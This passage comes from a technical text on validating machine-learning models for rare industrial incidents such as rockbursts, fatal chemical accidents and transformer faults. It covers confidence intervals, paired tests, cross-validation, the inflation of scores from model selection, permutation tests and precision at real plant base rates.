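| Strong rockbursts found by the same network, validation and test sets | 6 of 10 | 60% | 30–90% | 31–83% | 26–88% |
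| Strong rockbursts found by Rao and colleagues' model after oversampling | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100–100% | 44–100% | 29–100% |
| MHIDAS accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths found by the deep network | 2 of 7 | 29% | −5–62% | 8–64% | 4–71% |
| Ammonia accidents with one to ten deaths found by the network | 8 of 14 | 57% | 31–83% | 33–79% | 29–82% |

The rockburst network is very likely better than always predicting "moderate", which would be right for 39% of the collection. It may not be better than the best of the older formulas, whose reported accuracy of 51% lies inside the interval. For the deadliest MHIDAS accidents, the result is compatible with both a nearly useless model and a fairly good one.

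In the ammonia study by Tamascelli and colleagues, flagging the same number of incidents at random would find 22% of the fatal accidents on average, which is below the interval's lower limit of 29%. But the interval does not account for choosing the threshold on the same incidents.

The same formulas apply to precision and the false-alarm rate, with different denominators. In the ammonia study, 8 of 28 alarms were correct, so the Wilson interval for precision is 15–47%. The model raised false alarms for 20 of the 114 incidents outside the rare class, and the interval for that rate is narrower, 12–26%, because the denominator is larger.

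### When a model misses nothing

If a model finds all n rare cases in a test, a simple rule gives an upper limit for its true miss rate m. The chance of no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and using ln(1 − m) ≈ −m for small m gives

m ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model misses none of n rare cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. A model that misses none of 30 rare cases could therefore still have a miss rate of nearly 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). Showing with the same confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of rare cases takes about 300 of them without a miss.

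The approximation is inaccurate for very small n, but the exact formula still works. A model that misses 63% of strong rockbursts has a 5% chance of finding all three in a test set that contains three.

The rule gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The Clopper-Pearson interval in the table puts 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit for the miss rate is slightly higher, at 11.6% for 30 cases without a miss.

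### How many rare cases a test needs

To plan a test, engineers can solve the normal formula for n. Measuring a recall p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

If the expected recall is 80%, a margin of error of ten percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.16/0.01, or about 61 rare cases. A margin of five points requires about 246, because halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. The normal approximation is accurate enough here, since the expected recall is a guess.

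Few incident databases have that many. A 15% test set containing 61 strong rockbursts would require about 400 in total, ten times as many as the 254-case collection has. Even if researchers tested on all 40 strong rockbursts in that collection and trained on other data, the margin would be 12 points. It would be 15 points with the 27 or so MHIDAS accidents that killed 100 to 1,000 people, and 26 points with the nine partial discharges in the IEC TC 10 set.

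### Comparing two models on the same cases

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two models tested on the same cases, because they ignore which cases each model found. Suppose model A found 80 of 100 rare cases and model B found 70. Their Wilson intervals, 71–87% and 60–78%, overlap. If A found all 70 of B's cases and ten more, the evidence that A is better is still strong. If A found 25 cases that B missed and B found 15 that A missed, the evidence is much weaker, even though the recalls are the same.

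McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the models disagree. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that Dietterich found it preferable to a test that compares the two proportions directly. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. With b cases that only A got right and c that only B got right, the exact two-sided p-value is

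p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k)/2^(b+c), summed from k = 0 to the smaller of b and c

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the b + c disagreements. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good models, and researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. For the 100 rare cases above, a split of 10 to 0 gives p = 0.002, and 25 to 15 gives p = 0.15.

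If two models disagree on only five cases, the exact test gives p = 2/32 = 0.0625 even when one model is right on all five. The test therefore cannot find a significant difference with fewer than six disagreements. In the rockburst study, the smallest network graded 27 test cases correctly and the preferred one 24. If both were tested on the same 38 cases, the p-value is at least 0.25. It is exactly 0.25 if the smallest network got every case right that the preferred one did, plus three more, and higher if each network got some cases right that the other got wrong.

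The exact McNemar test is stricter than it needs to be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates how often the test would wrongly find a significant difference in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate should be close to 5%, but it averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value (or, if the split is even, half that probability from 1). The mid-p version's error rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario.

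For a 5 to 0 split, the mid-p value is 0.0625 − 0.03125 = 0.031, which is significant. Arawjo also recommends mid-p, and *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting results from medical AI, notes that researchers often prefer it for small and moderate samples. The exact test is still used. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), for example, applies it when two models disagree on fewer than 25 cases. Researchers need to choose the version before they see the results, because a 5 to 0 split is significant only under mid-p.

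An interval for the difference is more informative than either p-value. For paired yes-or-no results, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of cases before applying a normal-approximation formula. If the five disagreements occurred among 30 rare cases, A's recall in the test is 17 percentage points higher than B's. The interval runs from 0.4 to 31 points, so A may be much better than B or hardly better.

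Small test sets can also miss real differences. Suppose A's true recall is 80% and B's is 60%, with A alone finding 25% of rare cases and B alone finding 5%. With 30 rare cases, the exact test has about a 40% chance of detecting the difference, and the mid-p test about 52%. Detecting smaller differences takes far more cases. In a worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), McNemar's test had about a 25% chance of detecting the assumed difference in accuracy with 500 test cases, and nearly 80% with 2,000.

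Running the test on all cases compares the models' accuracy. To compare their recall on the rare cases, researchers should run it on those cases alone. Otherwise, disagreements about common cases can determine the result.

### Areas under curves and the bootstrap

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also depends mainly on the rare cases. A widely used formula by Hanley and McNeil gives its standard error. When common cases are plentiful, the formula reduces to approximately

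standard error ≈ A √[(1 − A)/((1 + A)n)]

where A is the AUC and n is the number of rare cases. For an AUC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.084 with ten rare cases and 0.042 with 40. With ten rare cases, increasing the number of common cases from 1,000 to 10,000 changes it by less than 0.001.

Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019), in *Validating the Validation*, found extreme examples in a comparison of models that predict whether chemicals are active in laboratory tests. On a test set with 32 active compounds and three inactive ones, a neural network had an AUC of 0.44, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.94. On another test set, with only one inactive compound, the network scored 0.62 and a support vector machine scored 0.97. The whole difference came from where each model ranked that one compound, and the researchers could not calculate an interval. A third test set had two active compounds and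 one inactive, so the only possible scores were 0, 0.5 and 1, and a model that guessed would get a perfect score one time in three.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of scores that have no simple formula for it, such as the area under the precision-recall curve. A program draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the score on the new set, repeats both steps thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

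Bootstrapping works only if the test cases represent the variety of cases that could have occurred, and a handful of rare cases cannot. If a model ranks three rare cases above all the common ones, it does so in every bootstrap sample that contains any of them, and the interval for the AUC runs from 1 to 1. If the test set has 100 cases, three of them rare, about 5% of the bootstrap samples contain no rare cases, which leaves the AUC undefined in those samples. Drawing the rare and common cases separately prevents undefined scores but does not make the interval more realistic.

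In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals for a single proportion covered the true value only 69% of the time with 15 cases and 91% with 100. Normal intervals had almost the same coverage. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 cases. The simulations did not include areas under curves, but bootstrap intervals for these areas are also affected by the lack of variety in resamples drawn from few cases. The relevant sample size here is the number of rare cases, so a test set of 2,000 records with seven rare ones is still far too small for the bootstrap.

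### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval combines the test result with a prior, which is a distribution that describes what the researcher believed about the recall before the test. For a proportion, the usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After a test in which the model finds x of n rare cases, the updated distribution is

Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior distribution. The prior works like extra test cases. A uniform prior (a = b = 1), which treats every recall from 0 to 100% as equally likely, adds one case found and one missed. The Jeffreys prior adds half a case of each. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys or Wilson interval for 40 cases or fewer. Their table gives a Jeffreys interval of 6.5–64.8% when two of seven cases are found.

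With a uniform prior, a model that finds three of three rare cases has an average estimated recall of 80%, with an interval of 40–99%. Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that the true recall exceeds a chosen value. With the same prior, finding eight of the 14 ammonia accidents gives a 70% probability that the true recall is above one half.

A stronger prior makes the interval narrower but can mislead. Suppose a model found 40 of 50 rare cases in an earlier test at other plants, and an engineer adds these results to a uniform prior. If the model then finds two of seven cases at a new plant, the combined interval is 61–83%. The seven new cases alone, with the uniform prior, give 9–65%. The narrower interval is right only if the model works as well at the new plant as at the others, which the new test was supposed to check.

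*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses uniform priors to avoid this problem. In its simulations with 3 to 100 test cases, Bayesian and Wilson intervals had close to the intended coverage, while normal and bootstrap intervals were too narrow. The main simulations favour the Bayesian method because the true proportions came from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When the true proportions came from other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the normal interval.

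The Bayesian approach is most useful for scores that combine several counts. To get an interval for F1, Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix, draw thousands of plausible sets of true proportions from the resulting distribution, and calculate F1 for each set. In the ammonia study, the network's F1 for accidents with one to ten deaths is 0.38, and this method gives an interval of about 0.22 to 0.56.

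### Related cases and other populations

All these intervals assume that the test cases are independent and come from the population in which the model will be used. The clustered records described in the previous section break the first assumption. If 30 strong rockbursts come from six tunnels, with five from each, a model that grades one correctly will probably grade others from the same tunnel correctly too. For groups of m cases whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is roughly

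n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, the 30 rockbursts provide as much information as ten independent ones. If results within a tunnel were always identical, they would count as only six. Finding all 30 would then be consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%, compared with 9.5% for 30 independent cases.

Standard corrections for clustering also need many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a normal-approximation interval adjusted for clusters was still too narrow for small test sets. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size, though the simulated data matched that model's assumptions. With only a few tunnels or sites, listing each one's results is safer than giving a single interval. Cross-validation creates another kind of dependence, because its models share training cases.

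No formula for an interval can correct for a test set drawn from a different population than the one the model will be used on. The interval of 29–82% for the ammonia network applies to further incidents like those in the test database, most of which were serious enough for a regulator or an industry body to record. An interval calculated from the inspected faults in the IEC TC 10 set would not apply to a model's recall for milder faults in transformers that are still running, however many cases the set had.

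## Cross-validation and choosing the best of many models

Cases in a test set cannot be used to train the model, which is a serious loss when the rare class has a few dozen cases. Cross-validation makes better use of a small database than a single split does, because it uses every case for both training and testing. An engineer divides the cases into parts called folds, trains a model on all the folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. But the usual formulas understate the uncertainty in the resulting score, and the score is too high if the engineer also uses it to pick the best of many models.

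### How 30 rare cases fall into folds

Suppose a database has 300 incidents, 30 of them in the rare class.

| Method | Models to train | Rare cases in each test fold | Rare cases left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold, stratified | 5 | 6 | 24 |
| Ten-fold, random | 10 | 3 on average | 27 on average |
| Ten-fold, stratified | 10 | 3 | 27 |
| Leave-one-out | 300 | 0 or 1 | 30 or 29 |
| Ten-fold, stratified, repeated ten times | 100 | 3 | 27 |

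With ten random folds, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one fold contains no rare case, which leaves recall undefined for that fold. Stratified cross-validation prevents this by dividing each class among the folds separately. Records that describe the same accident also have to stay in the same fold.

Even with three rare cases per fold, recall in a fold can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. It is better to add up the hits over all ten folds and report, for example, 18 of 30. Averaging scores across uneven folds can make a comparison depend on one case. The test set with a single inactive compound that Robinson and colleagues re-examined was one of three folds. The support vector machine had a higher average AUC than the neural network (0.67 against 0.57) only because of that fold. Over the other two folds, the network averaged 0.54 and the support vector machine 0.53.

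Leave-one-out cross-validation tests each case on a model trained on all the others. This leaves the most cases for training, but it can distort the AUC. Suppose 30 of 300 cases are rare, and a useless model always predicts the base rate of its training data. When the test case is rare, 29 of the other 299 cases are rare, so the model predicts 9.7%. When the test case is common, 30 of the other 299 are rare, so it predicts 10.0%. Every rare case therefore ranks below every common one, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

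Cross-validation tends to overstate a model's error slightly, because each model it tests is trained on fewer cases than the final one will be. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, simulated logistic regressions with 100 cases and 20 features. In one setting, models trained on all 100 cases had a true error rate of 28.7% on average. Ten-fold cross-validation estimated this rate at 30.4%, and a single 80:20 split estimated it at 33.3%.

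### Why the folds are not independent

In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases. A miscoded accident appears in nine of the ten training sets, so if it distorts one model, it will probably distort all nine. Each case is also used to train the models tested on the other folds. For both reasons, the errors in different folds tend to rise and fall together.

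Bates and colleagues show how this affects the uncertainty. With n cases in K folds, the variance of the average error is

(1/n) × [a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃]

where a₁ is the variance of a single case's error, a₂ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual formula keeps only a₁, as if the other two were zero. With 90 cases in ten folds, the bracket is a₁ + 8a₂ + 81a₃, so even a tiny covariance adds up.

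Bates and colleagues tested the usual confidence intervals for cross-validation on simulated data sets with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. The model was a lasso logistic regression. The intervals should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A correlation of less than 0.02 between the errors of any two cases is enough to produce an underestimate that large.

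A table with 1,000 features is more like word counts from accident reports than a list of gas measurements. With 100 cases and 20 features, the usual intervals missed the true value 14% to 18% of the time, a much smaller failure than with 1,000 features.

Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds usefully averages out the luck of the split, but it tests the same 30 rare cases each time, so the uncertainty from having so few cases remains. If the true recall is 60%, the standard error for 30 independent cases is 8.9 percentage points. Treating ten repeats as 300 independent tests would wrongly reduce it to 2.8 points.

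Roth checked the intervals on about 1,800 real data sets by cross-validating on half of each and comparing the result with the score on the other half. The common method is to divide the standard deviation of the five fold scores by √5 and multiply by 1.96. Nominal 95% intervals calculated this way contained the other half's score only 55% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, since the score on the other half has its own error and a standard deviation calculated from five numbers is imprecise. But even with these effects, independent folds would have given about 76%, which is still much higher than 55%.

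### Measuring the uncertainty by nesting

Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of this variance from a single run of cross-validation. Bates and colleagues therefore run many, each on part of the data:

1. Divide the cases into ten folds and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate on the other nine folds to get an estimated error rate.
3. Train a model on those nine folds and measure its error rate on the fold set aside.
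4. Record the squared difference between the two error rates, and the sampling variance of the second one.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions, then subtract the average variance from the average squared difference.

The squared difference reflects both the error of the cross-validation estimate and the chance variation that comes from having only a few cases in the held-out fold. Subtracting the chance variation leaves an estimate of the cross-validation error, which determines the width of the interval. In a simulation almost identical to the one with 1,000 features, these intervals missed the true error rate 13% of the time, compared with 28% for the usual intervals, and were about 1.5 times as wide.

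The method takes a lot of computing time. Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions, which required training about 20,000 models. That is easy with logistic regression but impractical with a large network. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, found that the intervals had good average coverage on data sets of 100 and 500 cases, but their widths varied a lot with fewer than 25 repetitions.

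In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved that intervals of the usual form become accurate as the number of cases grows, if the training method is stable, meaning that replacing one training case hardly affects the model's errors. With a few dozen rare cases, one accident can change a model noticeably. In another simulation by Bates and colleagues, which used linear regression with 20 features, the usual intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 cases.

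For recall, a practical approach is to treat the width of the ordinary confidence interval as a minimum. If a model finds 18 of 30 rare cases in cross-validation, the Wilson interval is 42–75%. Widening it by the factor of 1.6 from the simulation would give about 32–85%. The right factor for a particular database is unknown but unlikely to be below 1.

### The score of one particular model

Cross-validation trains ten models and scores them together, but a plant will use only one. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation estimate contains no information about whether the plant's model is better or worse than is typical for its training method. Cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many data sets of the same kind, so it won't show an engineer that an unlucky set of training cases has produced a worse model than usual.

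A test on separate cases does measure the particular model, but with few cases the result is imprecise. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, combine the two. They take the model's score on its own test set, then train models on many other random splits and average their scores. In the simpler of their two versions, the estimate is

(own score/σ² + average score/τ²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

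where σ is the standard error of the model's own score and τ is the standard deviation of true performance between models from different splits. Suppose a model is right on 63% of 38 test cases, with a standard error of 7.8 points, while models from other splits average 70% and their true accuracies differ by about 3 points. The combined estimate is 69%, because most of the gap between 63% and 70% is probably luck.

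In simulations with 150 cases, this estimate was at least about as accurate as the better of the two ordinary ones. The largest gains were modest. In a test on bicycle rentals with 80 training and 220 test records, the average estimation error fell by about 6%. When the training set was much larger than the test set, as in most incident studies, plain cross-validation did about as well. The method's nominal 95% intervals for the AUC covered the true value 85% to 93% of the time, so they are also somewhat too narrow.

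### Why the winner's score is too high

Researchers usually try several types of model with various settings and report the one that scores best. That model is usually one of the better ones, but it was probably also lucky on the test cases, which inflates its score.

If m equally good models have a true accuracy of p and n test cases, the expected best score is approximately

p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)

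where ρ is the correlation between the models' scores and c depends on m. It is 1.16 for five models, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 38 test cases and a true accuracy of 63%, the standard error is 7.8 points. The best of 20 independent models is therefore expected to score about 78%, although none of them is better than 63%.

Models trained on the same cases make many of the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated and differ less than independent scores would. The expected best score falls to 73% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 70% at 0.8. Choosing the best of 20 versions of one network with slightly different settings may inflate the score by only a few points, while choosing from 20 very different methods can inflate it much more.

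The effect is larger for the rare class. If 20 independent models each have a true recall of 60% and the test set has ten rare cases, the best of them will find 8.7 of the ten on average.

The five rockburst networks described earlier show how ordinary such a lead is. The smallest network scored 71% on 38 cases, but even if all five had a true accuracy of 63%, the best would be expected to score up to 72%.

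Roth measured the effect by picking whichever of ten model configurations, or ten random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training), had the best test score.

| Cases in the sample | AUC inflation, best of ten configurations | AUC inflation, best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| 200 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

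Seeds differ only by chance, so the effect of choosing among them nearly disappears in large samples. Some configurations really are better than others, and Roth compared the winner with a configuration picked at random, so the difference of 0.039 that remains at 10,000 cases is mostly a real advantage rather than inflation.

Roth also measured inflation when the candidates were different algorithms. It was 0.013 with one, five or 11 candidates, which Roth attributed to correlation between them. But selection cannot explain the inflation with one candidate, because there is nothing to choose between. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how inflation grows with the number of algorithms.

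### Training lengths and a threshold picked on the test events

Both MHIDAS studies reported the training length that had the highest area under the precision-recall curve on the evaluation records. The earlier study picked the best of four lengths for each of 30 classifiers (three models for each of five classes of deaths and five of injuries), and the ammonia study did so for each of 12.

The inflation from this choice is probably modest, because four versions of the same classifier have similar scores. Across Roth's data sets, stopping training at the point that suited the test data raised the AUC by only 0.008 on average, but half of those data sets had more than 1,900 cases. With 14 fatal incidents, as in the ammonia study, and a true AUC of 0.75, the AUC of the best of four versions with a correlation of 0.8 would be about 0.035 too high. With seven, the number of accidents with 100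 to 1,000 deaths in the MHIDAS evaluation, it would be about 0.05 too high.

The choice of length affects comparisons between models less, because every model was tested at four lengths. It could still favour the model whose scores vary most between lengths.

The choice of threshold in the ammonia study is a more serious problem. Tamascelli and colleagues picked 0.317 because it gave the highest F2 on the test incidents, 0.48. Flagging every incident would give an F2 of 0.38, so the same search would have given even a network that ranked the incidents at random at least 0.38. The rise in F2 from zero at the default threshold to 0.48 at the chosen one therefore overstates the network's advantage.

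The researchers could have got a fairer estimate with almost no extra work by dividing the 128 incidents into folds, choosing the threshold on all but one fold, and applying it to the remaining fold. They would not have had to retrain the network, since its weights came from MHIDAS.

### Nested cross-validation for tuning

The same idea works for any choice. It is also called nested cross-validation, which is confusing because the method of Bates and colleagues has the same name but a different purpose. Theirs measures the uncertainty of a score, while this one keeps tuning from inflating it. For the database with 30 rare cases, the procedure is:

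1. Divide the cases into five outer folds with six rare cases each, and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining cases, 24 of them rare, into four inner folds.
3. Use the inner folds to cross-validate every candidate, and choose the best.
4. Train the chosen candidate on all the cases outside the outer fold.
5. Test this model once on the outer fold, and record its predictions.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds, then calculate the scores from all the recorded predictions.
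7. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the whole database to produce the model for use.

A "candidate" has to include every choice the engineer makes by looking at results: the model type, features, penalty strength, amount of oversampling, training length and decision threshold. If any of these choices uses the outer fold, the score on that fold can be inflated.

With 20 candidates, the procedure trains 405 models to produce the score and 81 more to produce the final model. The score describes the whole procedure of tuning and training, since the selected candidate may differ between outer folds. If the five selected candidates are very different, there are too few data to determine the best settings, and a simple default may perform just as well.

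The inner models train on only 18 rare cases, and the inner folds test on six at a time, so the choice between candidates is unreliable. A shorter list is therefore better. If there is only one candidate, chosen before looking at the data, nested cross-validation is unnecessary.

### Tests on random numbers

Random data show most clearly whether a validation method is honest, because no model can truly beat chance on them. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, generated data sets of 20 to 1,000 cases with two equal classes and 50 random features. The correct accuracy was therefore 50%. They used two procedures, one simple (a statistical test to select ten features, then logistic regression) and one complex (stepwise elimination of features, then a support vector machine). They ran each 50 times at every sample size and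 compared five ways of validating it:

- **Everything outside the loop.** They selected features and tuned settings on all the data, then cross-validated the finished design. Accuracy was well above 50%, most of all in small samples, and the bias was still visible with 1,000 cases.
- **Only feature selection outside.** Accuracy was significantly above 50% at every sample size, for both procedures.
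- **Only tuning outside.** Accuracy was significantly too high at 56% of the sample sizes for the support vector machine, but at only 2% for logistic regression.
- **Full nesting, or a separate test set.** Accuracy did not differ significantly from 50% at 96.5% of the sample sizes, about what chance would produce.

Selecting features caused more bias than tuning because the procedures discarded most of the 50 features. In further tests with 100 cases, the bias grew with the number of features. It also grew with the number of settings tried for the support vector machine, but not for logistic regression. For a transformer table with a handful of gases and no feature selection, tuning could matter more, particularly with flexible models.

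Vabalas and colleagues then made ten of the 50 features informative. With full nesting, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% near 700 cases. When they made every choice outside the loop, the measured accuracy was too high, and often reached 100% with fewer than 60 cases. A perfect score on a small database is therefore a reason to check whether the researchers made any of their choices outside the loop.

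### What nesting cannot repair

Nested cross-validation corrects for choices made inside the loop, but not for choices about which results to publish. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies, with a median of 80 participants, that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. The correlation between the logarithm of the sample size and the reported accuracy was −0.70, so smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, although models should improve with more data. Poor validation may explain this, or researchers may publish the successes among small studies, whose results vary more by chance. Larger studies may also include more varied participants, who are harder to classify. The survey cannot separate these causes.

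Reported accuracy can also be too high when many teams test their methods on the same collection. Suppose 20 teams each develop a method with a true accuracy of 85% and test it on the 117 IEC TC 10 faults. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the highest is expected to be 89%, even if every team validates its own method perfectly. Readers who remember only that result have unintentionally used the test data to choose a method.

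An engineer working alone can cause the same problem. If the nested score is disappointing, the engineer may add a feature, redefine a class and run everything again. After ten such rounds, the engineer has made ten decisions based on the outer folds, and nested cross-validation does not correct for them.

Nested cross-validation cannot detect flaws that every fold shares. If investigators consistently coded the wrong cause, or the database includes only accidents that reached the newspapers, the training and test folds have the same error. The score will be accurate for similar records, but those may not represent the incidents that matter to a plant.

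### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether a model's score could be due to chance and tuning alone. It works by destroying any real connection between features and outcomes:

1. Run the complete procedure, including all tuning, and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that each incident gets the outcome of a randomly chosen one.
3. Run the complete procedure again on the shuffled data and record the score.
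4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and with 999 it is 0.001. Because every shuffled run goes through the same tuning, the test accounts for the luck that tuning adds. It fails if the engineer tunes the model once on the real labels and shuffles only for the final scoring. If several records come from one accident or site, the shuffling must also preserve those groups.

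For a fixed threshold, the p-value of the ammonia result can be calculated exactly. If the labels of the 128 incidents are shuffled, the chance that the 28 flagged ones include eight or more of the 14 fatal accidents is about 0.0025. The true p-value is higher because the researchers also chose the threshold and the training length on these incidents. A full test would repeatedly shuffle the labels, pick the best threshold and the best of the four lengths, and compare the resulting F2 with 0.48. Correcting for the four lengths alone raises the p-value to at most 0.01, so the ranking probably contains some information about which incidents were fatal.

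A small p-value shows only that the procedure found some connection between features and outcomes. The connection may be too weak to be useful, or it may come from a flaw such as an attribute recorded after the accident. The test also does not show that the model beats a simpler one.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers can guard against picking a lucky result by writing a plan before they look at any scores. The plan can state which incidents they will include, how they define the rare class, which features and models they will try, how they will choose between them, and which simple rule the chosen model has to beat. If they register the plan publicly, with a date, readers can compare it with the published paper.

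The plan should name one main score, because a researcher who can choose the score after seeing the results has another way to influence which model ranks first. Roth found that switching from one score to another changed the top-ranked model on 31% of data sets.

For 13 of the 28 experiments in Roth's study, Roth recorded a prediction before collecting the data, and ten of the 13 came true. In one of the other three, Roth expected a common way of combining models to inflate scores, but it lowered them slightly. Roth also set aside half of the data sets to check findings from the other half. Roth states that this was not a formal pre-registration, and nobody outside the project can verify when the predictions were made.

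A plan is less protective when researchers already know the data. Anyone who has read the literature on the IEC TC 10 faults knows which gas ratios and models did well on them, and will tend to plan accordingly. Publishing every result, not only the best, helps in that case. The supplement to Tamascelli and colleagues' ammonia study gives the results for all four training lengths, so readers can see how much the choice of length mattered.

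## From the database to a working plant

Even a fair test score applies only to cases like those in the database. In a working plant, serious failures are much rarer, information is less complete, and equipment and rules change. Checking a model there also takes much longer, because it means waiting for failures to happen.

### Precision at real base rates

Suppose a model has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its precision depends on the base rate π:

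precision = recall × π / [recall × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)]

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 94.7% |
| 10% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 15.4% |
| 0.1% (one case in 1,000) | 1.8% |

The model is the same in every row. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.05, or 18, so it raises the probability from a base rate of 0.1% to only 1.8%.

A model that scores each of a plant's ten process units once a day produces 3,650 scores a year. If one score in 1,000 concerns a unit in real danger, the model will raise about three true alarms a year and 182 false ones, or one false alarm every two days. If the plant has only one serious failure in ten years, operators will still see about 182 false alarms a year, roughly 2,000 for each true one.

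For half the alarms to be true at a base rate of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.09%. By the rule of three, showing that it is that low takes about 3,300 uneventful cases with no false alarms.

These calculations assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the model is used in a plant. The false-alarm rate will often change, because the cases that are not serious failures are milder incidents in an incident database but ordinary working days in a plant. A false-alarm rate measured on MHIDAS is therefore almost useless for estimating the rate on ordinary days.

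### Adding uneventful periods

To predict whether an incident will happen, engineers need records of times when none did. They can build a table with a row for each plant and month. The features describe what plant staff knew at the start of the month, and the label records whether an incident followed. Each row also needs a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation or number of start-ups, and can include recent near misses as a feature.

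Most attributes in an incident database, like ignition source and specific cause, are recorded only when there is an incident, so they can't be used to predict one at a working plant. The features have to come from records the plant keeps whether or not anything goes wrong, such as inspection results, overdue repairs and sensor readings.

Data from uneventful periods can look more plentiful than they are. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) uses 30-day windows of sensor data. Each window shares 719 of its 720 hours with the next, so a machine produces about 8,000 windows a year but only 12 that do not overlap. The paper warns against treating the windows as independent.

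Engineers rarely need data from every month without an incident. Suppose 1,000 plants have 35 incidents in five years, or 60,000 plant-months. Compared with using all the months, keeping the 35 incident months and 350 randomly chosen months without incidents (controls) raises the standard error of a simple comparison of averages by only about 5%. With one control per incident, the increase is 41%.

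Sampling the controls, here the uneventful months, at random leaves the weights of a logistic regression unchanged on average but inflates the predicted odds. The sample contains one in 171 of these months, so the engineer has to divide the predicted odds by 171, which is the same prior correction as after resampling. A prediction of 50% then becomes 0.6%.

Such a correction fails if the choice of controls depends on the features. Suppose maintenance was under way in 40% of incident months and 10% of uneventful ones. The odds ratio is then 6. If the engineer takes controls only from uneventful months with an inspection report, and maintenance was under way in 30% of those, the odds ratio falls to 1.6, and the model will greatly underestimate the danger of maintenance.

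### Incidents that nobody reports

Databases miss many incidents, and they miss some kinds more than others. *An Analysis of the Database Coverage of Industrial Accidents Involving Hazardous Materials* (1995) compared seven databases' coverage of accidents in Europe from 1984 to 1992. Together the databases described 535 different accidents, 70% of which appeared in only one database.

Such overlaps can be used to estimate how many accidents are missing, much as biologists estimate animal populations. If one database has 100 accidents, another has 80, and 40 appear in both, the first contains half of the second's accidents. If it also contains half of all accidents, the total is about 200. The method assumes that the databases record accidents independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they overlap more and the estimate is too low.

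The study's models estimated that 87 accidents happened a year, 14 of them fatal. The databases recorded 59 a year, 12 of them fatal, so they contained about 86% of fatal accidents but only 68% of all accidents. Fatal accidents made up 20% of the records but an estimated 16% of all accidents, so a severity model trained on these records would overestimate the risk of death even if every entry were correct.

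Many entries are incorrect. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *News Study Finds U.S. Chemical Safety Data Wrong About 90 Percent* reports that the Dallas Morning News analysed more than 750,000 US federal records and found that even the best national data on chemical accidents were wrong nine times out of ten.

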